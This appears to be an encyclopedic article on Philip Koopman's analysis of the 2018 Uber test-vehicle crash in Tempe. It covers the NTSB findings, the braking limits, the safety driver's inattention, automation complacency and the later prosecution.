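# Philip Koopman's analysis of the 2018 Uber test-vehicle crash in Tempe, Arizona

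## The crash, the federal investigation and Koopman's part in the debate

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle belonged to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (Uber ATG), which built and tested the ride-hailing company's automated vehicles. The car was steering itself, and an Uber ATG employee sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if anything went wrong. Herzberg's death is the first recorded death of a pedestrian in a collision with a self-driving car, though whether this car should be called "self-driving" became part of the dispute.

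Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who works on the safety of autonomous vehicles, wrote about the crash repeatedly over the next two years. He came to argue that the lesson of the crash was about Uber's safety culture, the shared values, attitudes and practices that determine how an organisation handles risk. He thought most commentators had wrongly focused on the software, the disabled brakes and the driver's phone.

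Most of what is publicly known about the crash comes from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates crashes and issues recommendations but cannot make rules. The NTSB investigated the crash for twenty months, and Koopman's argument has to be judged against its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

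### The car, the route and the safety driver

The car was a 2017 Volvo XC90 sport utility vehicle to which Uber ATG had added an automated driving system (ADS), hardware and software meant to do the whole driving task. A lidar unit on the roof used laser light to measure distances out to more than 100 metres in every direction. Eight radars and eleven cameras also covered every direction. Uber ATG had removed the third row of seats to make room for the computers.

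The ADS was still in development and would engage only on routes Uber ATG had mapped. On those routes it did all the driving, including lane changes, overtaking, turns and responding to traffic lights. The company capped its speed in Tempe at 45 mph and kept it off highways and out of heavy rain and snow, but did not restrict driving after dark.

The car was following an 11.2-mile loop that included downtown Tempe, one of five routes the company used in the area. The company's cars had driven the loop about 50,000 times, according to the NTSB, and the operator had completed it 73 times with the automated driving system engaged. She was on her second lap of the shift.

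She was the safety driver, responsible for watching the road and taking over when the ADS erred. The NTSB calls this role "vehicle operator", and Uber later called it "mission specialist". Uber ATG's procedures required her to monitor the road and the ADS, with her hands hovering above the steering wheel and her foot above the brake pedal, and to intervene in an emergency. She also had to report unusual events on a tablet in the middle of the dashboard. If she braked, steered or accelerated, the ADS would disengage at once. She was alone in the car, and Volvo's own emergency braking was off whenever the ADS was on.

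Herzberg began crossing North Mill Avenue eastward from the median, 380 feet south of the nearest crosswalk. The road was dry, and the car was approaching in the right-hand lane at about 44 mph. The posted limit was 45 mph.

### The last six seconds

Uber ATG played back the sensor data for investigators, and the NTSB drew up a timeline from it:

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label the ADS gave the object | Path the ADS predicted for it |
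|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (from radar) | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (from lidar, as are all later labels) | Static |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between static and the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
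| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | (safety driver takes the wheel) | |

At that speed the car covered about 65 feet a second, so Herzberg was about 350 feet away when the radar first detected her. The sensors worked, but the ADS had problems processing their output, especially in how it handled labels.

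The ADS predicted an object's path from its goal and its tracking history, meaning the positions where the sensors had already detected it. The goal depended on the object's label. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, would normally be given the goal of continuing along that lane. Whenever the label changed, the ADS stopped using the history and treated the object as new. It could not work out speed or direction from a single position, so it repeatedly predicted that Herzberg would stay where she was and did not treat her as an obstacle while she was in another lane.

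The table shows this happening repeatedly. At 4.2 seconds the lidar data produced a new label, "vehicle", so the ADS predicted a static path. The label then held for three-tenths of a second, long enough for a little history to build up, and the ADS predicted travel along the left lane instead. The label then changed several times in about a second, and each time the ADS lost the history it had just gathered. It lost the history again when the label switched to "bicycle" at 2.6 seconds. Throughout this time Herzberg was walking across the road towards the car's lane, and a second or two of her past positions would have shown this if the ADS had kept them together.

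Keeping the history might not have been enough. Whenever a label did last, the ADS predicted travel along the left lane, because that was the goal it assigned to vehicles and bicycles there. Only the label "pedestrian" would have removed that assumption, and the ADS never applied it. Even with that label, the outcome is uncertain, and the NTSB is not quite consistent on the point. In one passage, it says the ADS assigned no goal to pedestrians who were away from a crosswalk but might still predict a crossing from their observed speed, as long as the label persisted. In another, it says the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

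Within the braking limits that Uber ATG had set for the ADS, a car at this speed needs very roughly 140 feet to stop. When the ADS first applied the label "bicycle", 2.6 seconds before impact, the car still had nearly 160 feet. A correct prediction at that moment would, on paper, have let the car stop just in time.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the ADS changed the object's label back to "other". The object was now partly in the car's lane, and the ADS planned to steer around it to the right. Three-tenths of a second later, the label was "bicycle" again, the predicted path was directly in front of the car, and the steering plan no longer worked. The ADS detected an emergency for the first time but did not brake hard. Uber ATG had built in a one-second delay before the ADS would respond to an emergency, and only after that did it sound an alert and begin a plan for a gradual slowdown. (The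 car had already slowed slightly for an upcoming right turn.) The safety driver, who had been looking down until about a second before impact, turned the wheel with 0.02 seconds left. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and the driver braked 0.7 seconds later.

After the crash Uber ATG changed the software so that an object keeps its tracking history when its label changes.

### What the NTSB concluded

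The board adopted its report on 19 November 2019. The central finding, as in all NTSB accident reports, is a statement of "probable cause", meaning the board's explanation of why the accident happened, which is intended to prevent another. In American criminal law, the same term means sufficient grounds for an arrest or a search. The NTSB assigns no fault or blame, its investigations have no opposing parties, and federal law bars its reports from evidence in civil suits for damages.

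The probable cause in Tempe, the NTSB determined, lay in the "failure of the vehicle operator to monitor the driving environment" and to keep watch on what the ADS was doing. The reason it gave was that she was "visually distracted throughout the trip by her personal cell phone". It then listed three contributing factors on Uber ATG's side:

- "inadequate safety risk assessment procedures"
- "ineffective oversight of vehicle operators"
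- a "lack of adequate mechanisms for addressing operators' automation complacency", the last two words being the usual term for the decline in a person's monitoring of a system that usually works

The board called these three factors "all a consequence of its inadequate safety culture". It also cited two factors outside the company, "the impaired pedestrian's crossing of N. Mill Avenue outside a crosswalk" and the Arizona Department of Transportation's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing.

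The NTSB thus treats the driver's inattention as the cause and ranks the company's conduct below it, as a contributing factor. That ranking is open to challenge. Visual Expert, a human factors site, calls the conclusions "highly surprising" because the NTSB itself accepts that people are very poor at monitoring reliable automation. Readers can draw quite different lessons from the NTSB's statement, depending on whether they stop at the first sentence or read on to the safety culture.

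In March 2019 an Arizona county attorney found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. The safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

### The first weeks of argument

People disagreed about whether anyone could have avoided the crash long before the NTSB finished its investigation. The day after the crash, Jenkins (2018) reported in Fortune that Tempe's police chief, Sylvia Moir, thought the driver could have done little to prevent it. The police then released dashboard camera video in which Herzberg seems to appear suddenly.

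In IEEE Spectrum's *Video of Uber Self-Driving Car's Fatal Crash Raises More Questions* (2018), Noah Goodall, a transportation researcher in Virginia, estimated how long Herzberg had been in the road before the car reached her. She had crossed roughly 42 feet, which takes more than ten seconds at an ordinary walking pace and more than three even for a fast runner. Goodall suggested that the lidar had missed her, that the ADS had mislabelled her, or that it had labelled her correctly but mispredicted her movements. According to the eventual record, the ADS had mislabelled her, and this contributed to its mispredicting her movements. NTSB investigators also returned to the site at the same hour and found that visibility was considerably better than the video suggests.

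The NTSB released the first official data on 24 May 2018. According to its preliminary findings, reported in KQED's *Safety Agency*, the car's system first detected the pedestrian about six seconds before impact and determined that emergency braking was needed 1.3 seconds before impact. The final figures were 5.6 and 1.2 seconds.

### Koopman's background and first comments

In *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman*, Koopman (2023) told a congressional subcommittee that he had served as a US Navy submarine officer during the Cold War and then worked in industry, partly for automotive suppliers, before becoming a professor at Carnegie Mellon. He was also the lead author of UL 4600, a 2020 safety standard for autonomous products. The standard is built around the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In January 2020, NASA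 (2020) advertised a talk by Koopman that covered Tempe and "what it's like to write a safety standard for an ambivalent industry".

He had a commercial interest too. He co-founded Edge Case Research, as Cheddar noted in its 2018 interview with him, *Autonomous Vehicles Face Existential Questions of Safety vs Speed*, and he disclosed that he and his company work with various customers on improving safety. After Tempe he proposed written safety arguments and independent review, which are the kind of work safety consultants are paid to do, though that doesn't make his proposals wrong. He also had a personal stake, because he lives in Pittsburgh, where Uber ATG and others tested, and had encountered their vehicles as a pedestrian.

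In his earliest comment on the crash, made within days, Koopman told Science News for its article *First pedestrian death from a self-driving car fuels safety debate* that "until we know what happened, we can't really know what this incident means". He said any judgement would need details of the pedestrian's actions and the car's data logs.

By 2 April, Koopman had taken a position that did not depend on the logs. In *A Way Forward for Safe Self-Driving Car Road Testing*, an essay first published in the trade journal EE Times, Koopman (2018) argued that the public debate was about the wrong problem. People were asking whether they could trust self-driving technology with human lives, but the car in Tempe was a test vehicle with unproven systems, and its safety driver was there to keep failures in those systems from causing harm. He therefore considered it irrelevant whether the ADS had missed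 a pedestrian at night. He wanted to know why the safety driver had not prevented the crash. Blaming her would not explain that, he argued, because engineers had known for decades that relying on a lone human supervisor with nothing to ensure attentiveness was "asking for trouble".

Koopman asked developers to show that the safety driver always pays attention, that she has time to react, and that the vehicle responds to her commands, but not to prove their technology perfect before testing it. Two drivers might be enough to meet the first requirement if a company could show that pairs stay alert for a whole session. A head-up display outlining the pedestrians the ADS had detected would let a driver notice when the system had missed one. His safety standard was only that the car and safety driver together be as safe as one ordinary driver in an ordinary car.

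A week earlier, Robohub's *Almost every thing that went wrong in the Uber fatality* (2018) had similarly argued that developers must expect and plan for jaywalking, system failures and inattentive safety drivers.

Six days after the essay, Koopman reviewed the British government's 2015 code of practice for testing driverless cars and recommended it to American regulators. Under the code, companies were to keep test drivers from getting tired, but he objected that they did not have to collect data showing the drivers were alert or design the takeover mechanism to a recognised safety standard. He added that firing sleepy drivers does not fix the systemic problem, because their replacements will have just as much trouble staying awake. He took the same message to a Pennsylvania summit on autonomous vehicles on 9 April, and later that month to a forum in Beijing attended by the American and Chinese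 transport secretaries.

The April essay does not mention safety culture, which Koopman took up only in later texts. In November 2018, Uber ATG published a safety self-assessment alongside an outside review. Koopman (2018) observed in *Uber ATG Safety Report* that the review's emphasis would be consistent with a conclusion that poor safety culture and ineffective supervision of road testing were the root causes. He offered this as a hypothesis for the NTSB to settle. On 2 April 2019, he and Beth Osyk published *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, a technical paper on how a company could argue that its human supervision of road tests is safe (Koopman and Osyk, 2019). In December 2019, a few weeks after the NTSB adopted its report, Koopman wrote an essay that set out his full case and stated without hedging that a broken safety culture had made the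 crash possible.

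## Why Koopman set aside the software, the disabled brakes and the pedestrian

In the December 2019 essay, Koopman considered the popular explanations of the crash one at a time and rejected each as the lesson to draw from it. He agreed that the software had faults, that the safety driver was looking away, and that both contributed, but he worried that people who stopped at these facts would fix the wrong thing. Streetsblog's *Uber's Software Flaws Led to Fatal Crash* (2019), published twelve days before the NTSB adopted its report, is an example of the emphasis he objected to.

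### Testing safety and deployment safety

His reasoning has four steps:

1. A prototype has defects, and developers drive it in order to find them. Forbidding imperfect systems on public roads would in effect forbid road testing at this stage.
2. Safety on the road therefore rests on the safety driver, as he had already argued in April 2018.
3. Engineers who mend the defect behind one crash leave in place the defects they have not found, and any of those could cause the next crash.
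4. After a death in testing, people should therefore ask whether the company was testing safely, and not how mature its technology was.

For Koopman, testing safety depends on whether a company can put a driver who is alert and able to react behind the wheel on every trip. Deployment safety depends on how well the ADS drives when nobody is there to correct it. Even a crude ADS can therefore be safe to test under a good driver, while a very good one can be dangerous to test if the driver stops watching. Koopman thought the public debate kept confusing testing safety with deployment safety.

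Brad Templeton, who writes about self-driving cars, took a similar view in *NTSB holds hearing on Uber Fatality* (2019). He argued that every test vehicle has flaws that would lead to a crash if the safety driver were negligent, so blaming the flaws means blaming the whole practice of testing with safety drivers. A reader commented that it is negligent to drive at 45 mph with software that cannot predict where pedestrians will go.

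The safety of an automated driving system (ADS) and the safety of testing it overlap, and Koopman called them only "almost" entirely different. A test driver has more errors to catch if the ADS makes mistakes more often, and less time to catch them if the car is going faster. According to the NTSB, when Uber ATG resumed road testing in December 2018, it limited testing to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh and a top speed of 25 mph. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car at 25 mph needs about a third of the distance it needs at 44 mph. The lower speed therefore makes testing safer even if the driver is no more alert.

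### Uber ATG's limits on braking

Two systems in the car could have braked in an emergency. Uber ATG had restricted its own system, the ADS, and switched off the one that came with the Volvo.

The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, one of the factual documents behind the final report, describes the restrictions on the ADS. Uber ATG defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision would require deceleration above 7 m/s² (about 0.71 g) or jerk above 5 m/s³. Jerk is the rate at which deceleration changes, so the second limit governed how abruptly the brakes could come on.

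The one-second delay that followed is called action suppression. During the delay, the ADS checked that the hazard was real and calculated another path, and the safety driver could take over. She got no alert when the delay began, although IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reported otherwise.

If the ADS could still avoid the collision within its two limits, it then braked as hard as those limits allowed. Otherwise, as in Tempe, it gave only the alert and the gentle slowdown, and would not brake hard just to make an impact less severe.

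Uber ATG said it added the delay because of false alarms. Software in development detects hazards that do not exist, and braking violently for each one endangers the car's occupants and the traffic behind. In *NTSB Report implies serious fault for Uber in fatality* (2018), Templeton accepted this as a reason to leave hard braking to a human driver, but he saw no good reason for failing to warn the driver.

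A rough calculation from the NTSB's data shows what the restrictions cost. The ADS detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was doing 43 mph and had about 73 feet to go. Tempe police found that the car could brake at 0.92 times gravity on that road. Ignoring any lag in the brakes, the outcomes would have been roughly these:

| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Speed at impact |
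|---|---|
| What happened | 39 mph |
| No one-second delay, but both of Uber ATG's limits in force | 30 to 35 mph |
| 7 m/s² at once, with no limit on jerk | About 18 mph |
| The car's full braking capacity at once | None; the car stops about 5 feet short |

Removing the one-second delay alone would have helped only a little, though it drew most of the attention. The jerk limit meant the ADS needed 1.4 seconds to reach a deceleration of 7 m/s², and it had only 1.2 seconds before impact. After the crash, Uber ATG removed the delay, let the ADS brake to soften an impact, and raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³.

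### The Volvo system

The XC90 had factory-installed automatic emergency braking (AEB) that could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Volvo and Uber ATG gave the NTSB two reasons for keeping it off during tests. Volvo's and Uber ATG's radars used the same frequencies and were likely to misread each other's signals, and the car's brake module could not prioritize conflicting commands from the two systems. By December 2018, Uber ATG had moved its radars to another frequency and agreed with Volvo on which system's commands should take priority, so the AEB could stay on during tests.

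After the crash, Volvo simulated what its system would have done. It ran 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and crossing angle, and assumed the safety driver did nothing. The system would have sounded a warning 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before impact. In 17 of the 20 variations the car missed Herzberg, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph.

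Those results probably overstate the system's performance. Volvo was assessing its own product, and its model assumed ideal sensors and a pedestrian walking in a straight line at constant speed. The published specifications also indicate lower performance. The system handled pedestrians and cyclists at speeds up to 43 mph, slightly below the car's speed. It could slow the car by at most 28 mph for a pedestrian, or 30 mph for a cyclist, which would leave an impact at 13 mph or more.

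Physical tests support the simulation's result, though. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, drove the same model at the same speed towards a dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. This fits Koopman's estimate that the Volvo system had a good but imperfect chance of helping.

### Were the brakes beside the point?

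The NTSB treated the disabled brakes as more important than Koopman did. It concluded that Uber ATG "removed a layer of safety redundancy" by switching off the Volvo system without replacing its full capabilities, and that this increased the risk of testing on public roads. It reached a similar conclusion about designing the car not to brake hard when a crash was unavoidable. In testimony prepared for the Senate that month, the NTSB (2019) used the disabled Volvo system as its example.

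Koopman did not dispute that automatic emergency braking (AEB) would have made a death less likely. He wrote that any safety expert would rather have "both belt and suspenders". But he considered avoiding pedestrians the safety driver's job, and wrote that turning AEB back on "won't entirely prevent" the next death in testing.

Hardly any safety measure would pass that test. A second safety driver won't entirely prevent the next death either, since two people can be distracted at once. A camera that tracks the driver's gaze can miss a driver who is looking at the road but thinking about something else. Koopman recommended measures of this kind himself, so he can't have meant the test literally. He more plausibly meant that a company that fixes only the fault its last crash exposed will eventually have another crash. That seems right, and it is a reason to fix more than the brakes, but it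 doesn't show that the brakes are no part of the lesson.

The Volvo system also falls on the testing side of Koopman's own distinction. It was a finished product, already on sale, that protected people when a human driver lapsed. Whether Uber ATG left it on depended far more on how carefully the company ran its tests than on how mature the ADS was. The NTSB discusses the disabled brakes under the company's risk management, as one sign of a poor safety culture. Koopman could have used them as evidence for his conclusion.

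Koopman was right that the AEB could only be a backup. In Volvo's simulation it began braking 1.4 seconds before impact, when an attentive driver could already have been slowing down. A company could not have relied on a system that acted so late, and that Volvo had specified only for speeds up to 43 mph, to show that its testing was safe.

### Darkness

Koopman's emphasis on the safety driver would make little sense if no driver could have avoided Herzberg. That idea goes back to the Tempe police chief, who said Herzberg came "from the shadows right into the roadway", according to Freethink's *Self-driving Uber fatality*. Two law professors, Ryan Calo and Bryant Walker Smith, objected at the time in Stanford CIS's *Police release video of Uber fatal collision* that the car's sensors should have detected her. The sensors did detect her, and lidar does not depend on street lighting.

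To judge what a human driver could have seen, Koopman relied on a test that Tempe police ran four nights after the crash, with NTSB investigators watching. An officer of about Herzberg's height, in similar dark clothes, stood with a bicycle at the edge of the road. Another officer drove the crash car towards her and reported seeing her from 637 feet before the impact site. At 44 mph, a car takes almost ten seconds to cover that distance.

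The test settles the question of lighting, but it is weaker evidence of how soon an ordinary driver would have noticed Herzberg, because the officer was driving at 5 mph and presumably knew what to look for. The NTSB's estimate of the time available is much shorter. When the ADS first detected Herzberg, 5.6 seconds before impact, the car was still coming out of a curve, where drivers seldom look beyond their own lane. It reached the straight 3.9 seconds before impact, 243 feet away, as Herzberg entered the lane to its left. Counting from those two moments, the NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice her and start braking in time to stop.

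Four seconds is a comfortable amount of time to react, but two is tight for a driver who isn't expecting a pedestrian. So the NTSB said only that an attentive driver would "likely" have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. Koopman was too confident about human drivers when he wrote that 5.6 seconds was plenty of time, but he was right to reject the claim that the crash was unavoidable.

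### Jaywalking and drug use

Koopman thought Herzberg's crossing was ordinary behaviour, since the nearest intersection was 125 yards away and the median had a paved path across it. The path was a decorative brick pattern, and four signs on the median told pedestrians not to cross, but Uber ATG had good reason to expect people there. Its safety drivers told the NTSB that they routinely met jaywalkers, and its training course included motorised dummies that stepped into the road. Arizona law required Herzberg to give way, but also required drivers to take due care to avoid her. Robohub's *Uber's fatal crash* (2018) called the lawfulness of her actions "only marginally relevant" to how well the car and its driver performed.

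It is less clear whether the software's handling of jaywalkers contributed. The NTSB lists the lack of a jaywalking goal among the reasons the software failed to predict Herzberg's path. IEEE Spectrum went further and reported that the ADS could not classify anyone as a pedestrian unless they were near a crosswalk. Koopman wrote that the missing function did not contribute, because the ADS never labelled Herzberg a pedestrian. Templeton had earlier reported the same thing as IEEE Spectrum, but he published a correction after the NTSB's hearing.

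The evidence mostly supports Koopman. The NTSB says the automated driving system might have predicted a path for a pedestrian outside a crosswalk, which makes sense only if the system could recognise a pedestrian there. However, one sentence in the final report suggests otherwise, because it gives the absence of a crosswalk as part of the reason the system did not label the victim a pedestrian.

Koopman overreached on drug use when he wrote that nothing indicated that Herzberg's medical condition had substantively caused her death. The NTSB reported a level of methamphetamine in her blood that "strongly indicates impairment". It thought the drug could explain both her decision to cross and her failure to get out of the way. She looked towards the car only about a second before it hit her. The NTSB named her impaired crossing as a contributing factor.

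His argument does not depend on the factual claim, however. Children and distracted adults cross roads every day, and drivers have to allow for them. A company that tests an unproven vehicle in a city cannot demand that everyone nearby be alert enough to get out of the way.

### The fatality budget

Some commentators thought the crash was getting too much attention, since human drivers kill far more people. The headline of Techdirt's *Pedestrian Deaths By Car In Phoenix Area Last Week* (2018) gave the total as 11 deaths, only one involving a self-driving Uber. Koopman replied that such comparisons are statistically invalid because test fleets drive so few miles.

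Koopman proposed that testing should be no more dangerous than ordinary driving, and put the American average at roughly one pedestrian death per 500 million miles. Uber had driven more than 2 million automated miles by January 2018, according to Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *Uber Selects NVIDIA Technology to Power Its Self-Driving Fleets* (2018). The most recent million miles had taken 100 days, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Nvidia partners with Uber, Volkswagen in self-driving*. At that pace, Uber would have driven at least 2.7 million miles by the night of the crash. Streetsblog's *Car Companies Failed at Regulating Themselves* (2018) put the total at about 3 million.

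The expected number of pedestrian deaths is the mileage divided by the miles per death:

3 million ÷ 500 million = 0.006

If Uber ATG's cars had been as dangerous to pedestrians as ordinary traffic, the chance of at least one death by then would have been about 0.6%. At 10,000 miles a day, the fleet would have taken more than 130 years to reach a budget of one death. This is why Koopman set the budget for the early years of testing at zero, while allowing that a truly unavoidable death was possible. By the same benchmark, even Waymo, which had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2025, would have a budget of only about a third of a death.

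Estimating the danger of Uber ATG's testing from one death is harder. With one death in 3 million miles, the usual 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from about one death per 120 million miles to one per 500,000 miles. Every rate in that range is worse than Koopman's benchmark, but he chose the benchmark knowing that the victim was a pedestrian. Streetsblog's rate for road deaths of every kind, one per 86 million miles, lies inside the range. At that rate, the chance of at least one death in 3 million miles was about 3.4%.

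The national average also includes motorways, which have hardly any pedestrians and which Uber ATG avoided in its Tempe tests. A fairer benchmark for city streets would allow for more pedestrian deaths per mile. Several other companies were also testing, and whichever had the first death would have faced the same calculation. Robohub wrote in 2018 that the death might not mean much statistically but had come "uncomfortably soon". The mileage figures justify a target of zero deaths in early testing, but they are only modest evidence that Uber ATG's tests were unusually dangerous. The company's supervision of its drivers is a better place to look for such evidence.

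## The safety driver and automation complacency

Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was 44 and had worked for Uber ATG since June 2017. She had completed a three-week training course, had no reprimands on her record, and had earned a performance reward for the last quarter of 2017. A camera facing the driver's seat filmed her throughout the trip, so investigators could reconstruct where she was looking almost second by second.

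### Where she was looking

About 15 minutes before leaving the garage, Vasquez took a phone from a backpack and put it at the bottom of the centre console. The NTSB measured how often she looked towards that spot. The car spent almost 39 minutes on public roads and was moving for 31.5 of them. She looked down for 34% of the moving time, or nearly eleven minutes. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds and came on the first lap, on the same stretch of North Mill Avenue where the crash later happened.

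In the last three minutes before the crash, the safety driver looked down 23 times, and seven of those glances lasted at least three seconds. The final one began about six seconds before impact and ended about one second before it, so it covered most of the time in which the ADS was tracking Herzberg.

Streaming service records show that Vasquez's account played a television show continuously from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m. The crash happened at 9:58. She told the NTSB that her own phone was in her purse and that she was using the dashboard tablet, but the tablet's log shows that she last touched it 19 minutes before the crash. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death* (2023) reports that her lawyers later said she was looking at a messaging program for Uber employees on a work phone on her right knee, while the show played on her personal phone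 on the passenger seat. The camera's view did not include the phone in the console, so the video cannot show what was on its screen, but in either version she was not watching the road.

The tablet's log also records a moment when the safety driver reacted well. About 19 minutes before the crash, she received an alert that the ADS was disengaging. She took control within three seconds, logged the event and switched the ADS back on ten seconds later. She could respond to a problem when alerted to it, but a safety driver also has to catch problems that trigger no alert, which requires watching the road.

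### How Uber ATG watched its drivers

Until autumn 2017, two people rode in each test car. One sat behind the wheel, and the other, called an event tagger, sat beside the driver and used a laptop to note anything odd the car did. In September and October 2017, Uber ATG merged the two jobs. It told investigators that a new tablet had made note-taking simple enough for one person to do both, and that the change let it run more cars. Vasquez began training as a tagger and switched to training as a sole operator on 25 October.

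The NTSB concluded that removing the second person took away a layer of protection. A second person might have seen a hazard that the driver missed, and would also have reminded the driver to do the job. A driver probably would not have streamed television for forty minutes beside a colleague who was there to take notes. The remaining person also took on the tablet work, which meant looking away from the road.

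The cabin camera could have made up for some of this, but supervisors said they rarely reviewed the video. Uber ATG said it made random spot checks, but it could not document how often, and it said the checks usually followed a report of misconduct. Nobody had reported Vasquez, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had looked at video of her before the crash.

Even with these infrequent checks, Uber ATG identified 18 operators between April 2017 and February 2018 who had broken its rule against using phones. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine, although its disciplinary policy treated phone use at the wheel as grounds for dismissal. The true number was probably higher, because every car had a camera that could catch phone use but the company usually checked only after someone complained. In the middle of this period, Uber ATG also removed the second operator, who might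 have stopped drivers from using their phones.

### The valley of degraded supervision

Koopman and Beth Osyk's paper, *Safety Argument Consideration for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), offers a general account of why this kind of supervision fails. They argued that a safety case for road testing should support three claims:

1. The safety driver is alert and able to respond in time when the ADS fails.
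2. The safety driver deals with the failure adequately.
3. The ADS fails in ways, and at a rate, that a human can supervise effectively.

Koopman had already asked for alertness and timely responses in April 2018, but the claim about the ADS was new. It concerns what he calls supervisability, which is how well a person can catch and correct a system's failures, given how often and in what ways it fails. A company cannot establish this by studying its drivers alone, because a driver who supervises one version of the software well may supervise a later version badly.

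The underlying arithmetic is a product:

uncorrected failures per mile = ADS failures per mile × share of failures the safety driver does not correct

If the driver's share stayed constant, every improvement in the ADS would make testing safer. Koopman and Osyk argued that it rises as the ADS improves, because people stop watching a machine that hardly ever goes wrong. The numbers below are invented to show what can follow:

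| The ADS fails once every | The driver misses | An uncorrected failure occurs every |
|---|---|---|
| 10 miles | 0.1% of failures | 10,000 miles |
| 1,000 miles | 20% of failures | 5,000 miles |
| 1,000,000 miles | All failures | 1,000,000 miles |

From the first row to the second, the ADS becomes a hundred times more reliable, but the driver becomes two hundred times more likely to miss a failure, so testing becomes twice as dangerous. In the last row the driver is useless, but the car is still far safer. At worst, a driver misses every failure, so a sufficiently reliable ADS makes up for any amount of inattention. The danger is in the intermediate stage, when the ADS is reliable enough for the driver to become inattentive but not reliable enough to make up for it.

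Koopman and Osyk divided this progression into five regions:

| How often the ADS fails | What to expect of the safety driver |
|---|---|
| Frequently and dangerously | Should stop the test, since the car is not ready for public roads |
| Moderately often | Probably stays alert, because another failure is likely within seconds or minutes; the main risks are a poor response and, eventually, fatigue |
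| Infrequently | May lose focus and respond late or wrongly |
| Very infrequently, with most failures detected by the ADS itself | May cope even if fairly disengaged, provided the warning comes early enough |
| Essentially never | Is there in case the developers are wrong about "never" |

They call the middle region the "valley of degraded supervision." Failures there are still common enough to be dangerous but too rare to keep anyone alert. They drew two versions of the curve. In the one with weaker supervision, the car and its driver go through a period when they are less safe together than an ordinary driver in an ordinary car, which stronger supervision prevents.

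Koopman and Osyk drew both hypothetical curves to illustrate the problem and did not fit them to measurements from a test fleet. The lack of measurements matters because the valley exists only if drivers get worse at catching failures faster than the ADS gets better. If the driver in the second row of the invented example missed 5% of failures instead of 20%, an uncorrected failure would occur every 20,000 miles, and the better ADS would be safer to test.

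The research that the NTSB reviewed is good evidence for part of the model, the claim that drivers miss a larger share of failures as failures become rarer. The NTSB, which also listed Koopman and Osyk's paper among its references, cited work from 1982 showing that people detect failures less well when a system rarely fails. Researchers have found automation complacency in simulated industrial monitoring and in air traffic control, and the NTSB itself had found it behind the 1995 grounding of a passenger ship. This evidence does not show how much the share of missed failures grows, so it does not establish whether a particular test programme gets more dangerous overall as its software improves.

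Unless a company records how often its safety drivers need to step in and how often they fail to, it has no grounds for assuming that they are keeping up with its software. Koopman and Osyk therefore concluded that supervision should become stricter as an automated driving system goes from immature to moderately mature, and that a company can safely relax supervision only when the system can drive almost as well as a human on its own.

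Uber ATG relaxed its supervision instead. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, wrote in a concurring statement that the company had dropped the second person because "everything was going so well", and he called this automation complacency on the company's part too. Landsberg was inferring a motive, since the company attributed the change to the tablet and the larger fleet.

When Uber ATG resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again. It also installed a camera system that sounds a chime and sends a report to a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds. The company cut the time a driver could spend at the wheel to four hours a shift, with a compulsory break after two. Before the crash, drivers could go 4.5 hours without one.

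### The prosecution

Tempe is in Maricopa County, but a potential conflict of interest meant that neighbouring Yavapai County decided whether to charge Uber, KQED reported. Yavapai's county attorney, Sheila Sullivan Polk, declined to charge the company but said the police should investigate Vasquez further, according to Fortune (2019).

A Maricopa County grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in August 2020. She pleaded not guilty, according to DW's *Safety driver charged in fatal Uber crash* (2020). Streetsblog New York City's *Human Driver of ‘Driverless’ Car Charged in 2018 Ped Death* (2020) reported that street safety advocates objected that prosecutors were holding Vasquez accountable but not her employer.

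In *Defendant’s Motion to Remand for a New Determination of Probable Cause*, her lawyers, Kratter and Morrison, asked the court to send the case back to the grand jury. They argued that prosecutors had withheld evidence that she was not watching the show, and had let the jurors compare her with the driver of an ordinary car when the fair comparison was with another person monitoring an automated one. Research on complacency could matter legally to the second argument, because a reasonable person watching a reliable machine will be less vigilant than a reasonable person driving. Other parts of the motion are weaker. Kratter and Morrison wrote that her conduct "barely cracked" the NTSB's top ten concerns, but the NTSB listed its findings in the order of its analysis rather than by importance, and it named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause.

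Vasquez pleaded guilty in July 2023, before the case reached trial, to endangerment, or recklessly exposing another person to a substantial risk of imminent death or physical injury. The original charge could have brought eight years in prison, according to newmobility.news' *Driver convicted for deadly accident in Uber's self-driving car* (2023). She was instead sentenced to three years of supervised probation, and the court could reduce the conviction to a misdemeanour if she completed it.

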